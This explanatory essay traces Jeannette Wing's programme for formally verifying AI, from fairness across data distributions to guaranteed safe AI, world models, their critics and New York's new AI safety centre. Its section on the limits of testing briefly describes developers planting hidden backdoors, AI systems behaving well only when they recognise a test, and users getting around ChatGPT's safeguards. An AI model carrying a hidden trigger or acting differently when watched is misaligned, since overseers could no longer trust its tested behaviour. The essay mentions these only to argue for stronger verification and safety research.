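Wing also worked on fairness for more than one distribution, since a tool that is fair on one can be unfair on another. Suppose a recruiting tool accepts five of the ten applicants in each of two groups, so the gap between acceptance rates is zero. The next applicants are of the same kinds, but in the first group the kinds the tool accepts are 20% more common and those it rejects are 20% less common. In the second group the reverse is true. The acceptance rates are now 0.6 and 0.4, although the tool and the sizes of the groups are the same.

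Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, found this effect in the COMPAS records. An existing method produced a classifier with a gap of at most 0.02. After they reweighted the records, the gap rose to at least 0.2, even though the distribution of each individual feature barely changed.

Their remedy, from a paper Wing co-wrote, treats training as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner proposes a classifier, and the adversary searches the permitted reweightings for the one that produces the largest gap between groups. This calculation is manageable once each group's total weight is fixed. The gap becomes a penalty in the next round, so the learner has to propose a fairer classifier. In a similar outer game for accuracy, the adversary puts more weight on the people the classifier gets wrong. The final classifier chooses at random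 among those from all the rounds.

Mandal and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the gap is at most 2ε under every possible weighting of the training examples. Wing later asked for this kind of guarantee, one that covers a whole class of distributions, but this class is too large to be useful. As with fairness under every distribution, a weighting can put all of each group's weight on one person, so any two people from different groups must have similar chances of acceptance. Two people in the same group must also have similar chances, because both chances must be close to that of anyone in the other group. The tool therefore has to give everyone nearly the same chance, whatever their qualifications.

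In their experiments, the researchers restricted the class so that each person's weight could move only a limited percentage from its starting value and each group's total weight stayed fixed, as in the recruiting example. They used four datasets of about 2,000 examples each, including COMPAS and one on law students, and randomly split each into training and test data five times. On most datasets, the new method's gap grew more slowly than that of three existing fair methods as the permitted change increased. Accuracy on the original data fell by up to 5–10%.

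The theorem does not cover these experiments. It requires a number of rounds proportional to *n*/ε², where *n* is the number of training examples. For about 1,300 examples and an ε of 0.05, that is roughly 500,000 rounds, but the researchers used five for demographic parity. They also used a heuristic for a step that is NP-hard in general. The results are good evidence that the method helps, but a user would still have to check any particular classifier's gap. Reweighting also cannot add a kind of applicant missing from the data.

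Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, instead assume that the people within each group stay the same while the groups' shares of the population vary. If a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall acceptance rate can be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on the mix. The width of that range, 40 points, is the parity gap. A model with no gap has the same acceptance rate for every mix, so nobody needs to know the mix in advance.

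This guarantee is useful, but it rests on an assumption that failed in the recruiting example, where the groups kept their sizes but their members changed. Taturyan and colleagues consider the mix of groups the main source of bias after deployment. A company that starts advertising at new universities will probably change both the mix and the members, and someone who knows the company has to decide which changes D should allow.

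Another option is to enforce fairness as decisions are made. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops "fairness shields", programs that monitor a classifier's decisions and overrule some of them so that the gap between groups is within a set limit at the end of a period. If the limit is five points and 30 of 100 applicants from one group are accepted, the shield must ensure that at least 25 of 100 from the other are too. The guarantee covers the people who actually applied, so there is much less need to predict who will apply, but some applicants will get a different decision because of who else applied in the same period.

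### Proofs written by AI

AI can make proofs easier to find. A model writes the proof in a formal language, and a small, separate program checks every step. Readers can then accept the proof without trusting the model, as long as they confirm that the formal statement expresses the claim they care about.

AI can write verification tools as well. Two researchers at Stony Brook University spent two months building Vibecheck with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Vibecheck came second in VNN-COMP 2026, settling 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, with no penalties for wrong answers. These results are strong evidence that it works, but nobody has proved it correct. Its verdicts would be easier to trust if it produced proofs that a checker could confirm.

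The same approach suits ordinary software, where an AI system can write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. The specification has to cover every property that matters. If P requires only that a sorting program return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will accept the proof. P also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

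For Wing's programme, making proofs easier to produce helps most where the property P is clear and true but its proof is long. It might settle some of the cases in which verifiers ran out of time. It cannot help where P is false, as it was for 662 of the text problems, because there the network needs to change. AI can also draft D and P, but a proof checker cannot establish whether next year's applicants will fit D, or whether demographic parity is the right kind of fairness for the job.

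## What influence has the article had on computing and AI safety research?

Wing's article had 136 citations in May 2026, according to Crossref, a registry in which academic publishers record what their articles cite. This count is a poor measure of influence because a passing mention counts as much as a paper built on Wing's formula. It also misses many AI papers, which appear as preprints or in conference proceedings whose citations are not reported to Crossref.

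Later researchers could have taken the list of properties, the call for formal methods or the formula D, M ⊨ P from the article. The list and the call are hard to trace to Wing because other people were already making both. For example, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* appeared in the same magazine in July 2022 and looks like a sequel, but the three had already set out its programme in a 2016 preprint, more than three years before Wing's. The programme covers how to model an AI system's environment, how to write the system's specification and how to represent a component that learns. It also calls for faster verification tools and correct-by-construction design.

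Two other roadmaps have separate origins. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues wrote *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, first released in 2022, after a workshop in Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which began in 2020. They discuss what a specification for an autonomous system must cover, including resilience, security and regulation. In *Never trust, always verify* (2022), Tidjon and Khomh review principles that governments and international organizations had proposed, then suggest their own set of properties. These works are good evidence that many computer scientists shared Wing's concerns by 2022, but not that her article was the source of those concerns.

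The article's clearest link is to AI safety research. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define a family of proposals for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, and name Wing's article as one of seven central examples. Wing is the sixteenth of the paper's seventeen authors, and each of the seven examples has at least one author among those seventeen. The citation shows that Wing and her co-authors see her programme as part of this family, but it is weak evidence that anyone outside the group adopted it.

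### From data to consequences

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

Assumptions about data are not enough to verify a program that doses insulin, because each dose changes the patient's blood sugar and therefore the program's next input. Readings collected under an older dosing program are a poor guide to the readings a new one will produce, so the verifier also needs information about what each dose does. For a program that labels photographs, a distribution of photographs may be an adequate D, because the program usually has no effect on which photograph comes next.

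Suppose a simplified patient's blood sugar changes between readings according to

g′ = g + r − ku

where g is the current reading, g′ the next one and u the dose in units. Each unit lowers the reading by k, which lies between 20 and 40, and food raises it by r, which lies between 0 and 30. The program gives (g − 120)/40 units when g is above 120, and nothing otherwise. The specification is that the reading never falls below 70.

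The proof has two cases. If g is above 120, the next reading is lowest when r is 0 and k is 40, which gives g − (g − 120), or 120. If g is 120 or less, the program gives no insulin, and the reading cannot fall because r is never negative. So a patient who starts at 70 or above never falls below 70. The proof uses only the ranges of r and k, not their probabilities.

| Wing's formula | Guaranteed safe AI | The pump |
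|---|---|---|
| M, the learned model | The AI system, with the hardware and software around it | The dosing program |
| D, assumptions about data | World model | The equation for g′ and the ranges of r and k |
| P, the property | Safety specification | The reading never falls below 70 |
| ⊨, tools that establish P | Verifier | The two-case proof |

The world model takes the place of D, but it is closer to E, the environment in ordinary verification, which Wing had replaced with D. It is also much larger than most examples of E. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, if possible by including too much rather than too little. In the example, running might lower a patient's reading from 80 to 50 without any insulin. If the world model left out exercise, the proof would apply only to a patient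 who never exercises.

Some specifications need no world model. "The pump never gives more than five units at once" concerns only inputs and outputs, so a verifier can establish it from the program alone. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold in every possible world at the top of a 0-to-5 scale. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. The top level resembles fairness under every distribution, which Wing rejected as too demanding. It has the same drawback, because some specifications, such as a limit on the patient's blood sugar, cannot hold in every possible world.

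Dalrymple and colleagues use the word "safety" more broadly than researchers in formal methods do. In formal methods, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment, such as the first reading below 70. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the word to the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form. They mention truthfulness and the ability to explain actions as possible examples, and allow specifications that compare several runs of a system, as demographic parity does. Their "safety" can therefore include properties that Wing lists separately.

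"Guaranteed" is also a broad term, since the verifier may supply either a formal proof or a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. When neither is possible, the definition accepts an estimate of that limit that becomes correct as computing power grows. Such an estimate can be wrong at any given time, so readers still need to check which kind of guarantee a "guaranteed safe" system has.

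### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers can find dangerous behaviour, but failing to find any does not prove that there is none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its precautions within a day.

Rare failures are one reason. The paper suggests that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even that inference is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about three million miles without a failure. The inference also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around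 self-driving cars once they are used to them.

Hidden failures are harder still. A developer can plant a backdoor that makes a system behave badly when given a secret input, and can design it so that finding it without knowing that input would require solving a hard cryptographic problem. An AI system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. More testing of the same kind does not help with either problem, because the tests do not cover the dangerous case.

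This argument is convincing against relying on tests alone for a guarantee, but it gives less reason to think a world model will do better. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers could test their theory of loads and materials on one beam at a time, and nobody has a comparable theory of how people will respond to a chatbot.

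### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson makes this objection at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that a proof applies to symbols, and that biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules that can be written in symbols. Even with perfect rules, a verifier would need accurate data on the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular person's cells. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. This is a more modest version of Fetzer's old objection, because it concerns how good the models are rather than whether proofs about physical systems are possible at all.

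Dalrymple and colleagues already concede part of it, writing that even a perfect model of physics would not determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest describing a set of things each person might do, without probabilities, and proving that the system is safe whichever of them people choose. The pump proof treats food this way. But the method works only while the set is small. If the set for a chatbot's users included every possible response to advice, somebody could respond to any advice by hurting themselves, and no chatbot would meet the specification.

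They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a policy proven safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly as *n* grows. A pump that takes a reading every five minutes goes through 288 steps a day. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety is 75% after a day and 13% after a week. To guarantee 99% over a year, ε must be about one in ten million.

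Someone then has to show that ε is that small. If errors are independent, being 95% confident would take about 30 million readings without a model error, or roughly a year of readings from 300 patients. This is feasible for insulin pumps, but no such records exist for an AI system that does things nobody has seen before. The world model then has the same problem that counted against testing.

Another reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and a world predictable enough for those plans to succeed should be predictable enough to model. This seems too quick, because a system that plans to cause harm needs only one plan that works and can correct its course along the way, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might follow.

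The last reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and Wing claims the same advantage for D. But a mistake in the equations for tyre grip can undermine a proof without affecting the result of a road test, which takes place on a real road. Proof covers more cases than testing, but it applies to a description of the road rather than the road itself. A developer has good reason to use both, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow a safety case to combine theoretical and empirical arguments.

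### Harm and its context

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, so no single formula will satisfy everyone.

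They think narrower specifications are often good enough. For example, a specification for AI that does medical research could limit how dangerous the molecules it finds may be. The difficulty then is choosing the right specification, since a molecule below the limit may still be harmful in combination with another. They also want societies to deliberate collectively about how much risk is acceptable, which is sensible, but a verifier can't do this for them.

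Narayanan and Kapoor had raised a different problem two months earlier, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their example is a phishing email, a message that tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The text may be identical to an honest marketing email, and the harm lies in the link, which the attacker can add later. A model given only a request for a persuasive email lacks the information to tell the two apart. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mainly where that information is available, such as in the software that scans incoming mail.

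Their essay criticizes attempts to make models safe by training and testing them, but its argument also applies to proof, because a theorem about M cannot supply a fact that M never receives. Guaranteed safe AI can partly address this problem because its guarantees cover a whole system in a setting, which the world model describes. A bank that uses a model to answer customers can specify who the customers are and what the software may do with their accounts, but the company that trained the model and sells it to thousands of customers cannot. The two positions are compatible for specialized systems but not for general-purpose models, which worry Dalrymple and colleagues most.

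### Where the programme has gone

The largest public investment in this approach is Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as its director. Its original plan was to have advanced AI help experts build a world model and a specification for one use, such as balancing an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper", a component with its own proof, would then check a more powerful AI system's actions before they took effect. The plan answers the objections above fairly well, because a grid has known equipment and measurable failures. But a successful gatekeeper for a grid would be only weak evidence that anyone could build one for a general assistant.

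The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of researchers from companies, universities and governments, includes verification but gives it a limited role. It divides safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The part on development has the same structure as M ⊨ P: specify the behaviour, design a system to meet the specification, then verify that it does. The document recommends several layers of defence rather than proof alone, so that a failure in one layer need not be a disaster. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark helped to organize the conference and also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so the document's interest in verification is not wholly independent of that paper.

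Engineers have had the most success where they can describe a system's surroundings by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues cite controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars as examples, and say that writing safety specifications is routine in automatic controller design. For systems that deal with the economy or human users, they expect AI will have to help write the world model, perhaps as a probabilistic program that people can read.

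### Wing's later work

Wing's talks have changed less than the field has. The notes on her June 2025 summer school lecture, *Trustworthy AI*, still use the formula D, M ⊨ P. They do not introduce a world model, although one of Wing's examples is a self-driving car, whose steering affects what its cameras see next. The notes do point to two existing tools that could help with such systems, hybrid automata and differential dynamic logic. Both describe machines that combine discrete steps, such as a decision to brake, with continuous motion.

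Language models appear mainly as a new reason for concern. Wing's 2024 slides included chatbots that invent references, and the 2025 notes mention hallucination only in passing, without proposing a property that would rule it out. The notes also apply the Belmont principles, which American ethicists drew up in the 1970s for research on human subjects. Respect for persons means telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. Beneficence means weighing risks against benefits, as when a self-driving car has to "decide" whom not to harm, and justice covers the fairness of risk scores in court. Disclosure is easy to check without a proof, but the other two principles require someone to make judgments before a verifier can start.

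In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, named Wing interim co-director of the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, together with Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, who also has a background in software verification. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that the centre will connect more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their own institutions, and will independently evaluate the most advanced AI models. Its funding includes $30 million from private donors and $25 million from the State University of New York, and its researchers can use Empire AI, a $500 million computing project.

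Hochul argued that the state needs independent tests because too much is at risk to rely on companies' own assurances. From January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act will require large developers of frontier AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Independent testers could help the state judge what the companies report.

Testing comes first in the announcements. Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026) lists the centre's tasks as independent tests of frontier systems, scientific research and the training of safety experts. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026), researchers will examine whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. The state plans to recruit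 in several fields, including formal verification, the mathematical limits of AI, hardware security, interpretability and alignment.

Wing has said little in public about how she will divide the centre's effort between testing and proof. Keswani (2026), in *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*, quotes her hope that AI "will do no harm", which is close to the question she used to define safety in 2021. When New York set up Empire AI, she told Columbia University that academia could focus on the science underlying AI and on ensuring that deployed systems are trustworthy. Leading a testing centre is consistent with her article, which listed testing among the approaches AI needs besides proof. Testing is also a realistic choice for frontier models because researchers can do it now, while nobody yet has a specification and a world model that would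 support a general proof of their safety.
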